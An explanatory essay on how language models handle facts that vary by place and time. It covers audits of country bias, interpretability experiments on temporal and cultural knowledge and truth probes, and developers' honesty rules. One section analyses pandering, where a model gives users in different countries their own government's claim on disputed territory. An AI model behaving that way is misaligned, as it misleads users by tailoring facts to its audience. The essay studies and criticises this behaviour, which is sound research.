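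But an average doesn't show which users get the wrong answers. A Chinese speaker in Germany is likely to get the wrong country's rules repeatedly, while one in Shanghai never does. Wang and Suresh note that newcomers are also least able to spot the mistake, because they don't yet know the local institutions. But they warn that constant requests for clarification burden the same people, who may not know the terms needed to reply. They recommend that models ask which country the user means when the answer clearly depends on it, or at least state the assumed country at the start.

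A scope statement adds only a few words to an answer and causes no delay. It works only if readers notice it and know what to do next, and none of these audits measured what users do with an answer. The direct evidence is anecdotal. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that had applied American tax rules to Canadians. Those errors were found because a professional checked the advice, and there is no count of errors in advice that nobody checked.

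In an emergency, a model that doesn't know where the person is can list the emergency numbers for several countries, labelled by country, and then ask for the location. This is better than guessing silently, which may give a useless number, or only asking, which delays the answer. LocQA would count that list towards US bias if it included 911.

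## Experiments inside models: how time, place and truth are represented

A model can often guess a user's country when asked, yet answer other questions as though the user lived elsewhere. Its answers alone don't show whether the country affected the computation. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can run the model themselves, record what it computes at each step, and change a step to see how that affects the answer.

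### The tools

A model splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as an *activation*, a list of up to a few thousand numbers, which it revises in a series of layers, often about 30. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *feed-forward block* then processes each token's activation separately. The model predicts the next token from the last token's final activation.

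Researchers can change this computation in four ways:

- *Knocking out attention* stops chosen tokens from receiving information from a chosen earlier token. If the right answer becomes less likely, the model was using that connection.
- *Patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another run with a slightly different prompt. If the answer moves towards that of the first run, the activation carried the information that made the difference.
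- *Ablation* switches off a component, such as one attention head.
- *Steering* adds a fixed list of numbers to an activation, which pushes it in a chosen direction.

A *probe* changes nothing. It is a simple classifier trained on recorded activations, and it can find information that the model never uses.

### How "in 2010" selects an answer

The correct ending to "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" depends on the year. It is Real Madrid for 2010 and Juventus for 2020. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) examines how four models use the year in prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". Each model had 7 to 8 billion *parameters*, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The findings are averages over many such prompts, but the Ronaldo example illustrates each step.

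Niwa and colleagues first looked for the tokens that receive information about the year. The right answer became less likely when they knocked out attention either from "Cristiano Ronaldo" to "2010" in the early and middle layers or from "for", the last token, to "2010" in the middle and later layers. Knocking out attention from "played" to "2010" had little effect. Information about the year therefore reaches the answer by two routes, one through the name and one directly to the last token.

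To test how the year affects the model's representation of a name, they ran the 2020 prompt but replaced the activation at the name's last token with the one from the 2010 run. The model's score for the 2010 answer rose and its score for the 2020 answer fell. Scores for any answers from other years hardly moved. A general "2010" signal, estimated from other names, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect. The patched activation seems to hold something like "Ronaldo as of 2010", not just "Ronaldo" with a date attached.

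The words "played for" then determine which attention heads copy information from the name to the end of the prompt. Removing what the most relevant heads copied changed the model's top answer in 52 to 67 per cent of prompts, compared with 8 to 12 per cent for similar heads chosen at random.

On the direct route, attention heads copy a signal about the year to the word "for", and the feed-forward blocks turn it into a preference for one club. When Niwa and colleagues transferred only this signal from one run to the other, they recovered 37 to 49 per cent of the difference between the two runs, but almost nothing if they held the feed-forward blocks fixed.

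The effects of the two routes are roughly additive, and both contribute on most prompts. The route through the name accounted for 64 to 75 per cent of the combined effect for questions about who held an office, but 20 to 46 per cent for questions about sports teams.

This is good causal evidence that a stated year can select among stored answers. But the experiment includes only facts that the models recalled correctly, so it explains only correct recall. It also uses English prompts that begin with the year. A token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so information about the year cannot pass through the name if the year comes after it. Niwa and colleagues did not test places, and a prompt such as "In Wales, the default speed limit is" may work differently.

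### Components that specialise in time

In an earlier paper, *Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025), Park, Yoon and colleagues found attention heads that matter for dated facts but not for timeless ones, such as the number of sides of a triangle. They call these *temporal heads*. Ablating two of them in Llama 2 7B lowered the average probability of the right answer from 29.7 to 25.6 per cent for dated facts, but only from 61.8 to 61.7 per cent for timeless ones. In the smaller Phi-3-mini, ablating one head lowered the average probability for dated facts from 35.4 to 26.0 per cent.

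The heads also respond, though less strongly, to "in the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they do more than detect digits. In one case, when the model was asked who was president of Russia, adding a single head's output from other prompts corrected its answer from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. But models with these heads ablated kept most of their ability to recall dated facts, which would be expected if information about the year reaches the answer by several paths.

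In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) studied the feed-forward blocks instead. They used *transcoders*, which imitate a block with many more units, called *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B they found 31 features that respond to any year and about 40 that respond to each particular year from 2020 to 2024. Some of the year-specific features are tied to events, including one for the coronavirus pandemic.

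Reversing and amplifying the 31 general features lowered the score for how well the model's answers to questions about 2020 matched the expected ones from 0.91 to 0.38. Doing the same to 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74. But the model scored 0.51 when the question had no explicit year, so the intervention lowered the score more than removing the year would have.

Setting a date was harder than removing one. Amplifying the features for 2020 in questions that named no year raised the score from 0.07 to 0.18, compared with 0.35 when the question stated the year. Amplifying the features for 2024 made almost no difference. Govindan and colleagues suggest that the wording of the question still supplied a conflicting date. They also did not alter the attention heads, so the new date may not have reached the parts of the model that use it.

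### Old and new answers in the same model

A model whose training text contains both the old and the new Welsh speed limit may answer "30 mph" even if it has learned the new one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new head of state or football coach. They tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, before instruction tuning. They counted a case as a conflict if the model favoured the old holder when the question had no date, but clearly favoured the new one when the question began with "As of" and a suitable date.

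The models favoured the old holder in 53 to 54 per cent of all cases. Among cases where the model gave the new holder reasonable probability once it had the date, only 4 to 10 per cent were conflicts. So a stored but unused answer is one cause of outdated replies, but these figures don't show that it is the main one.

Patching one activation from the dated run into the undated run, usually in the upper layers, changed the answer in 72 to 85 per cent of the conflicts. Steering with the average difference between dated and undated activations succeeded in 29 to 62 per cent, compared with 18 to 31 per cent for a random direction of the same size.

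Patching works best in the upper layers, but Hossain and colleagues found that steering worked at least as well in early layers, where patching had almost no effect. In Mistral 7B, steering corrected 45 per cent of held-out conflicts in early layers and 32 per cent at the best layer for patching. An intervention can therefore show that changing an activation changes the answer without showing where the model normally makes the choice, so the patching result doesn't establish that the preference for the old answer is located in the upper layers.

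Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, trained probes to pick out facts that had changed since a model's training data ended. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen changed fact higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.80 to 0.93 across six models, while existing methods based on correctness or uncertainty scored 0.49 to 0.56.

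No model can contain news from after its training, so these probes can't be detecting the changes themselves. They probably rely on earlier clues, such as what kind of post someone held or for how long. They do better than a simple estimate of how often such facts change. If software could check only a fifth of the answers, choosing them with the probe would find 63 per cent of the outdated facts, compared with 49 per cent for the simple estimate.

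A second probe, closer to the subject of truth at a time, separates wrong answers that used to be right from those that match no past holder. For example, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, a post he had once held. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, it named someone who does not appear in the recorded list of coaches. The probe distinguished the two kinds of error with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. However, a name that often appears with a club may produce a different activation for that reason alone, even if the model has stored no dates.

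### Two versions of the current year

Many chatbots receive today's date in hidden instructions. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested how broadly such a statement affects a model by measuring in two ways which year the model treats as current.

The first measure uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model normally continues with "was", and after "In 2050 there" with "will". The tense-based year is the first year for which present and future forms together are more likely than past ones. In 13 models without instruction tuning, it differed from the year the training data ended by an average of 0.85 years. The second measure, the year a model gives when prompted for it directly, depends largely on instruction tuning. When the researchers added a fixed number of years to every date in the tuning examples, the stated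 year moved by almost exactly that number.

They then told models "The current year is" followed by each of 351 years from 1900 to 2250. In a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, which they had tuned on prompts that state the year, the stated year matched the prompt in 94.6 per cent of cases and the tense-based year in 1.7 per cent. The tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so most of the failures were not near misses. Larger models varied a great deal:

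| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Tense-based year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

The two years also seem to depend on different parts of the model. In OLMo 2 7B, replacing a single direction in the activation of the year's last token changed the tense, and this worked from layer 4 to layer 22. The tokens and layers that mattered for the stated year varied with the wording of the question. Editing the 1-billion-parameter model's weights could shift either year while barely changing the other.

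A model that can repeat today's date may therefore not have adjusted everything that depends on it. A model whose training ended in January 2023 and whose instructions give the date as December 2026 could answer "2026" when asked for the year and still write that Wales "will" lower its speed limit. The experiment measures verbs, though, not which facts a model selects. Ahmed and colleagues did test facts, and models that received only a date usually kept the outdated answer, although many may not have learned the newer one. The results for Ronaldo and the office holders suggest that a date is more effective in the question than in the instructions, but none of these experiments compared the two directly.

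### Place: knowledge that the language alone does not bring out

GPT-4o answered "orange" when researchers asked it in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", the right answer for Japan, when they asked about pumpkins in Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, using questions with two options, one American and one from another country. They compared English questions that began with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey" with Turkish questions that named no country, and did the same for Russian, French and Bengali.

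Naming the country raised the share of local answers by 35 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 22 points in Gemma 2 27B. This comparison also changes the language, so weaker performance in the other languages could explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the gap shrank greatly when one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, was added to the question in the local language.

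Veselovsky and colleagues then used patching to find where the country affects the answer in Gemma 2 9B. They ran a question that named the country and labelled its options A and B, then copied the last token's activation into a run that named no country and labelled the options 1 and 2. Patching after early layers had little effect. Patching after late layers made the model answer with a letter, so the patch had carried over a finished answer. Patching between roughly layers 23 and 30 made the model more likely to pick the local option by its number, so the activation there carried a preference for the local answer that the model could still apply to the other list of options.

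They also made a steering vector for each country by subtracting the average activation for questions that named no country from the average for questions that did. The table gives the percentage of local answers from Gemma 2 9B. The fourth column uses an average vector that leaves out the country being tested.

| Country | Language only | Steered with its own vector | Steered with other countries' vectors | Country named |
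|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62 | 78 | 68 | 88 |
| France | 60 | 67 | 64 | 90 |
| Russia | 55 | 74 | 69 | 86 |
| Turkey | 56 | 70 | 68 | 91 |

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the language alone did little to help this model pick the right answer. Steering brought out some of the missing local knowledge, but always less than naming the country did. In open-ended writing, however, steering produced more varied and less stereotyped stories than naming the country did.

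The most surprising result is that vectors from other countries help, since nothing in them comes from the country being tested. Veselovsky and colleagues found that steering still helped when the answer options came from several countries, which suggests that the vectors do more than push the model away from American answers. Perhaps they make the model rely more on the language of the question as a clue. The experiments concern names, cities and customs, so a vector that makes a Turkish name more likely may not help with questions about Turkish tax law.

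### How a truth probe works

A truth probe starts with sentences whose truth is not in doubt, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false versions of them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, describe the usual method. Researchers record the activation *h* at the final full stop of each sentence and subtract the average activation μ. They then find a list of weights *w* for which

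*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·(*h* − μ)))

is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a *truth direction*. The further an activation lies along it, the more confidently the probe classifies the sentence as true.

High accuracy on such sentences doesn't guarantee that the direction represents truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it got negated sentences backwards, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, as though it measured only whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers it classified both kinds of sentence correctly. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions for arithmetic appear in later layers than those for simple facts, and that telling the model to judge correctness changes the direction.

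*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. Probes trained on one kind often transferred poorly to another, but probes trained on all five worked well. The activations therefore seem to contain both general and specialised truth directions. Of the five, fictional truth is the most like truth that depends on place, since "Holmes is a detective" is true in the stories but not in legal history.

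Earlier sentences can also change a probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting and contradicting sentences before a statement and found that the probes generally responded to them. A probe should respond this way if the earlier sentence says which country the statement is about. But irrelevant text often affected the probes too, so a change in output is weak evidence that the model has evaluated the statement in a new context.

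### How supplied text changes the direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured what supplied text does to the difference between true and false. They took four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and gave them statements, with instructions either to support or to refute each one. For every statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, which gave a *truth vector* *v*. They did this once with a relevant passage in the prompt and once without, then compared the two vectors by angle and size:

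- angle: θ = arccos(*v*_with · *v*_without / (|*v*_with| |*v*_without|))
- relative magnitude: |*v*_with|² / |*v*_without|²

Suppose *v* is (1, 0) without the passage and (1, 1) with it. The angle is 45 degrees and the relative magnitude is 2, so the passage has turned the vector and moved the true and false responses further apart.

All four models showed the same three phases. In the early layers, the two vectors were almost at right angles. In the middle layers, the angle fell sharply, reaching its minimum near layer 15 in the two larger models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller ones. After that it stayed level or rose, and in three of the models it rose when the passage contradicted what the model had learned. The relative magnitude usually peaked in the middle layers. In the final layer it was mostly a little above 1, and for Llama 3.1 8B it ranged from 1.01 to 1.34.

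These measures show that supplied text changes how the two responses compare, especially when the text conflicts with stored knowledge. Neither measure can show whether a passage has turned a false statement into a true one, because reversing every label in the data would reverse each truth vector, both with and without the passage, and leave the angle and relative magnitude unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent link between the measures and changes in the probability that the model answers "true" or "false".

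### Why models might develop a truth direction

A language model learns to predict text without labels showing which sentences are true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that it learns to separate true from false because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two events in the same article were about twice as likely as chance would predict to both be marked as not having happened. When one statement in a document is false, a model that detects this can better predict the next.

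To test the idea, they built an artificial world in which every subject has exactly one correct attribute. Each training example contains two subjects with their attributes. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. With many possible attributes, knowing which kind of example it is improves the prediction of the second attribute by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

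bits. This is a full bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

Small models trained on 99 per cent true examples memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training steps. A probe could not separate true examples from false ones until about 7,500 steps, when its accuracy rose suddenly. The researchers worked out the mechanism in a simplified version of the model. The model retrieves the subject's correct attribute and subtracts the one given in the example. If the two match, they largely cancel, which leaves a shorter activation. The model then rescales activations to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a direction that a probe can find. The rescaling also makes the model more confident about the next attribute after a true statement.

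Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism, and their toy models are far simpler than real ones. But they found a related effect in Llama 3 8B, where the correct ending of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones.

Facts that vary by place or time violate the assumption that a subject has one correct attribute. Suppose the subject is "the default speed limit on a lit street" and 30 mph is its most frequent attribute in the training text. The mechanism would treat 20 mph as false, even in a document about Wales in 2024. The mechanism would work if the subject were "the default speed limit on a lit street in Wales in 2024", but the model would first have to combine the place and date with the rest of the subject. The route through the name that Niwa and colleagues describe does something similar with years.

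### Whether models represent truth at an index

An internal representation of "true at this index" would have to change when the place or date changes but the sentence stays the same, and the model would have to use it. None of these experiments has found a representation that meets both conditions.

The Ronaldo experiment comes closest to showing that a model uses such a representation, because changing the activation changes the answer. But it shows how a model finds the value for a date, which corresponds to value(*c*, *e*) in McCarthy's notation. Judging whether a statement is true at that date, or ist(*c*, *p*), is a different task. A model could do it by looking up the value and comparing it with the statement, but Niwa and colleagues didn't test this. Elbadry and colleagues' second probe separates answers that were once right from those that never were, but it doesn't identify when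 they were right. Elbadry and colleagues also caution that changing an answer by steering along a direction doesn't prove that a model normally uses that direction.

Sentences like "Paris is in France" are true at the stated place and date, true almost everywhere, and the most common version in the training text, so a truth probe could be responding to any of these properties. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar problem in which a probe trained only on cases where a model follows its instructions cannot separate truth from the answer that the instructions prescribe. Testing the probe on more cases of the same kind doesn't expose the mistake. The remedy is to include cases where the properties the probe might be responding to differ.

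Speed limits supply such cases. "In March 2024, the default on a lit street in Wales was 20 mph" is true, but it becomes false if we replace "Wales" with "England" or "2024" with "2022", and for most of the training text's history 30 mph was the usual figure. Suppose a probe trained on other subjects reversed its verdict with each replacement. If patching the activation of "Wales" into the English sentence then changed both the probe's verdict and the model's own judgment, that would be strong evidence of truth at an index. (Using probes to test honesty raises further problems, which a later section covers.)

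The interventions on time and place all used models with at most 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading chatbots. Govindan and colleagues expect larger models to have more room for specialised components, which might make a representation of time easier to find, but they lacked the transcoders and computing power to check.

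## Specifying honesty when the answer depends on the user's location

Suppose a model has learned both the English and the Welsh speed limits and gives someone in Swansea the English one. To decide whether that is dishonest, we need a rule for questions that don't name a place. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. These contain parts of such a rule, although most of their examples concern other problems.

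### OpenAI's rules

The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026, with a post about the changes, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's release notes, lists no later version up to 24 November. The *Model Spec* has five core values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

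OpenAI also has a policy on *localisation*, or adapting a chatbot to a country. It is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. OpenAI promised in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) that localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

Taken literally, the promise would rule out correct answers. A student in Tallinn who asks for the emergency number should get 112 and one in Chicago should get 911, and those answers differ in substance. A more sensible reading is that localisation may change which place the model takes a question to be about, but not what it tells people about that place. Asked for the speed limit, a Welsh version of ChatGPT could then answer "20 mph" where an English version answers "30 mph", but both would have to give 20 mph for Cardiff. The post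 doesn't make this distinction, but the promise is hard to keep without it.

The promise depends on a ranking of instructions. A model may set aside instructions of the lowest rank, called "guidelines", when the context suggests it should. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ruled that localisation of products such as ChatGPT may override guidelines but nothing above them. The principle of taking an objective point of view ranks one level higher, so a local version has to keep it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found these "red-line principles" unchanged.

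There is an exception for legal compliance. If a country's law forces a model to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each response what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also mark anything that the law made it add. In India, for example, it is an offence to publish a map of the country that differs from the official one, which includes Aksai Chin. A chatbot there could show the official map, label it as the one Indian law requires, and say that the law prevents it from showing others.

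The 2025 version covered ambiguous questions in a section called "Consider uncertainty, state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". According to Mowshowitz's summary, the new version says a model should cover every reading of an ambiguous question if it can, and seek clarification as needed. In a related 2025 example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the Sun is in miles. OpenAI counts a reply in kilometres as misleading unless the model mentions that it can't answer in miles. By the same reasoning, a model that gives English law to someone who asked about Wales misleads them unless it mentions that the law it gave is for England.

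The new version also has several pages on using context, such as memories of earlier conversations. A model that remembers that a user lives in Cardiff has good reason to assume her question is about Wales. According to Mowshowitz, the model shouldn't let such information override the details of a request, so it should still give the English speed limit if she asks about Bristol. But it should also, where possible, use the information silently or naturally. That could cause trouble if she moved to Bristol last month, because she couldn't tell from a bare "20 mph", as she could from "In Wales, 20 mph", that the answer relies on her old address.

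These rules describe how models should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" them. In OpenAI's tests, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance, but an overall score shows little about how models handle questions that don't give the user's location. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

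### Anthropic's constitution and an earlier proposal

Anthropic published its current rulebook for Claude, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. In it, Askell and Carlsmith generally favour good judgment over strict rules and explain the reasons for the rules they do include. They describe the document as a work in progress that Anthropic will revise. They write that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes and should not create false impressions, even with technically true statements.

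Claude should also be *calibrated*, meaning that it should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. With a missing place, this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model is 99 per cent sure of both limits, but thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance that the question is about England and a 30 per cent chance that it is about Wales. The probability that 30 mph is the right answer is then

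0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

"I'm about 70 per cent sure it's 30" is perfectly calibrated, but the user will probably conclude that the model is unsure of the law. If she then looks up English law, she will find 30 mph and feel reassured, even if she lives in Swansea. If the model instead answers "It's 30 in England and 20 in Wales", she can see that it is unsure which country she is in.

The constitution also allows Claude to answer within a framework that is clear from context. For example, Claude can explain what a tarot card stands for without claiming to believe in tarot. A country's law can be a framework too. On a website for learner drivers in Wales, Claude can answer "20 mph" without adding that this is the limit in Wales. But the framework has to be clear to the user as well. In the audits, models applied American or Chinese rules to questions that named no country, often without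 mentioning it. A user who doesn't share that assumption gets a false impression.

Requiring every answer to end with "laws vary, so check your local rules" wouldn't show users which place the answer is for. It could also teach a model to care more about protecting itself than about the user. Askell and Carlsmith fear Claude may learn this if developers train it always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest.

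In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Lukas Finnveden and colleagues proposed standards based mainly on whether an AI system's statements are true, partly because that is easier to check than what the system believes. They wanted systems to avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system should have been able to recognise as such. If three in ten people who ask about the speed limit live in Wales, answering "30 mph" without saying where it applies could be negligent, even though the model believes that is the limit in England.

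Evans and colleagues also proposed institutions to judge such statements before and after a system's release, and warned that governments might misuse these institutions to impose their own version of the truth. For now, companies mostly write their own rules. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, observe that there is little independent guidance on how to write them.

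### Four candidate rules

No developer has published the following four rules in this form. They are original to this comparison, and deliberately simple.

- *Belief*: say only what you believe to be true.
- *True location*: say only what is true where the user really is.
- *Best estimate*: say what you believe to be true at the place and date the question most likely concerns, and name them when they matter.
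- *Every place*: say only what holds at every place the question might still concern.

We can try them on four cases:

- *Unknown location*: a user asks for the default limit on a street with lights and names no place.
- *False location*: a user in Cardiff says she is in Bristol and asks for the default limit "here".
- *Changed law*: Welsh ministers scrap the 20 mph default in 2027. A user in Cardiff then asks a model whose training text ends in August 2026.
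- *Disputed border*: a user in India asks whether Aksai Chin is part of India.

The table shows what a model could answer under each rule.

| Rule | Unknown location | False location | Changed law | Disputed border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | "30" or "20" | "30" | "20" | Whatever it believes |
| True location | Only the limit where the user is | Only "20" | Only the new limit | Arguably "yes" in India and "no" in China |
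| Best estimate | "30 in England" | "30 in England" | "20 in Wales as of August 2026" | Whatever it believes |
| Every place | "30 in England, 20 in Wales" and so on | The same list | The same list, dated August 2026 | Only what all sides accept |

The belief rule handles the changed law well because it treats an out-of-date answer as a mistake, not a lie. It resembles the definition of honesty behind MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. But the rule is inadequate when the user's location is unstated, since a model that has learned both limits could give everyone the English one without breaking it.

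The true-location rule is a standard of accuracy rather than honesty. It can count the model as dishonest because the user in Cardiff lied about her location or because the Welsh ministers changed the law. The rule also fails when she truthfully says she is in Cardiff but asks about Bristol, because it requires the model to give her Cardiff's limit of 20 mph. The standard of negligent falsehoods would excuse the model in the first two cases, unless it could have searched for the new law and didn't.

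The every-place rule permits useful answers, because an answer that names the place it applies to is true wherever the user is. It also permits vague answers like one in the 2025 *Model Spec*. When a user asks about "legal insider trading", the approved reply begins by explaining that company insiders may trade if they follow the rules of "the country's securities regulator". This is true in many countries, but it doesn't tell the user what the rules are. The weakness of the every-place rule is that users can be wrong or lie about where they are. If the model can never rule out a place, it has to keep listing countries even after the user has named one.

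The best-estimate rule avoids these problems for speed limits. More exactly, let *i* be a place and date, *P*(*i*) the model's probability that the question is about *i*, and *A*(*i*) the answer it believes is correct for *i*. The model picks the *i* with the highest *P*(*i*) and gives *A*(*i*). It also names *i* if *A*(*j*) differs from *A*(*i*) for some other *j* that is likely enough to matter.

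This version can give a less likely answer because it chooses the most likely place. Suppose the probabilities are 40 per cent for Wales, 30 per cent for England and 30 per cent for Scotland. The model would answer "20 in Wales", but there is a 60 per cent chance that the user needs the figure of 30. It is better to add up the probabilities of places that share an answer and start with the most likely answer, as in "30 in England and Scotland, 20 in Wales".

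In the false-location case, "30 in England" is honest, though useless to a user in Cardiff, because she can see what the model assumed and knows she isn't in England. If she had also mentioned paying council tax to Cardiff, the model would have conflicting evidence and should ask about it. A claimed location is one kind of premise, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August change to the *Model Spec* that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

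A model could abuse the rule by choosing whichever country gives the more welcome answer and calling that choice an estimate. To prevent this, the estimate has to be the one the model would give if asked neutrally which place the question was about. The rule also adds nothing to the belief rule in the case of the disputed border, because the question already names the place.

### Facts that vary and claims in dispute

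A user's location helps a model answer a question about a speed limit because it is evidence of which place's limit she is asking about. It doesn't help in the same way when people in Delhi and Beijing ask who owns the Aksai Chin plateau, because they are asking about the same place. If the model gives each of them their own government's claim as the answer, it is pandering to them. A theory like MacFarlane's, on which some truths depend on who is judging, would be a poor justification for doing so.

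We can check for pandering by writing the question out in full, with its place and date, and then changing only the person who asks. A user in Bristol and a user in Beijing should get the same facts when they ask "What was the default speed limit in Cardiff in March 2024?" or "Who controls Aksai Chin, and who claims it?" The best-estimate rule should therefore also say that once the question is complete, the facts in the answer must not depend on who is asking, although the tone, language and amount of explanation can.

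Some questions that seem purely factual involve a dispute. India's official area of about 3.29 million square kilometres includes roughly 120,000 that Pakistan or China controls. A model that gives the official figure to Indian users and a smaller one to Chinese users would take a different side with each group. It could instead use one more sentence to give everyone both figures and explain the difference.

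Sometimes a user needs to know what a particular country requires or teaches. A company that prints maps for sale in India needs to know which border Indian law requires, and the answer is the same for a printer in Shanghai. A student in India may need the answer her examiners expect. The model can give it as the position of the Indian curriculum without asserting the claim itself, much as standpoint logic labels each claim with whoever holds it.

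Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch tested models on such disputes in *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2024). Their test set, BorderLines, covers 251 disputed territories and 49 languages, with a multiple-choice question about each territory in the languages of the countries that claim it. For example, a model has to choose whether the Spratly Islands belong to China, the Philippines or Vietnam, once each in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese. They measured how often the answers agreed across languages and whether the answers favoured the country whose language the question was in.

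The models often gave different answers in different languages. A model may have learned different things in each language rather than pandering, since Chinese text about the Spratly Islands differs from Vietnamese text. Each answer could then count as honest under the belief rule. But Li and colleagues also found that changing the instructions given with the questions could strengthen or weaken the bias, so the models were responding to cues about their audience as well. These results are limited evidence about today's chatbots, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and had to pick one claimant, whereas a chatbot can reply that the islands are in dispute.

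Li, Fiona Luo and colleagues followed up with *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2025), in which they gave models Wikipedia passages along with the questions. Passages in several languages made the answers more consistent and less biased than passages only in the language of the question. This suggests that software should widen its search to sources from every side when asked about a disputed border, but narrow it to the relevant place when asked about a speed limit.

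OpenAI's principle of an objective point of view is better here than repeating only what all sides accept, which would avoid pandering but let any government remove a fact from the answer by denying it. Under the 2025 version, a model should describe the significant views on a question and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. On Crimea, for example, a model could tell every user that Russia controls the peninsula and claims it. It could also say that in 2014 the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity, a count that Russia can't dispute even though it rejects the resolution.

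A developer still has to use judgment to set the proportions, because it must decide whose acceptance counts. Counting governments gives a different result from counting people or international lawyers. But the developer can then use the same proportions for every user.

### Whether to answer, ask or give both

The best-estimate rule requires a model to name the place "when it matters", and a calculation can make this more precise. Suppose again that there is a 70 per cent chance that the question is about England and a 30 per cent chance that it is about Wales. (England has about 18 times as many people, so the model would need some evidence for Wales, such as a mention of the bridges over the Severn between the two.)

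We can measure every cost in units of one extra message, so asking which country the user means costs 1. Let *h* be the harm of believing the wrong limit, and suppose that reading a second figure costs 0.1. Suppose also that one in five users in Wales would overlook the words "in England". The model has four options:

- It answers "30 mph". Three in ten users get the wrong limit, so the expected cost is 0.3*h*.
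- It answers "30 mph in England". Of the 30 per cent who meant Wales, 24 points notice and ask again, and 6 points don't notice. The expected cost is 0.24 + 0.06*h*.
- It asks which country the user means, at a cost of 1.
- It gives both limits, at a cost of 0.1.

The table gives the expected loss from each option at three levels of harm. The lowest level might apply when the user is only curious, and the highest when a wrong answer could lead to a speeding fine.

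| Option | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 2 | *h* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 mph" | 0.06 | 0.60 | 6.00 |
| "30 mph in England" | 0.25 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| Ask | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Give both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Giving both limits is best unless a wrong answer does very little harm. The bare "30 mph" is better only if *h* is below 1/3. If the model gives just one limit, it should name the country whenever a wrong answer is worse than an extra message (*h* above 1). Naming the country also makes it less important to ask where the user is, since asking beats the bare answer once *h* exceeds about 3.3 but beats the labelled answer only once *h* exceeds about 12.7.

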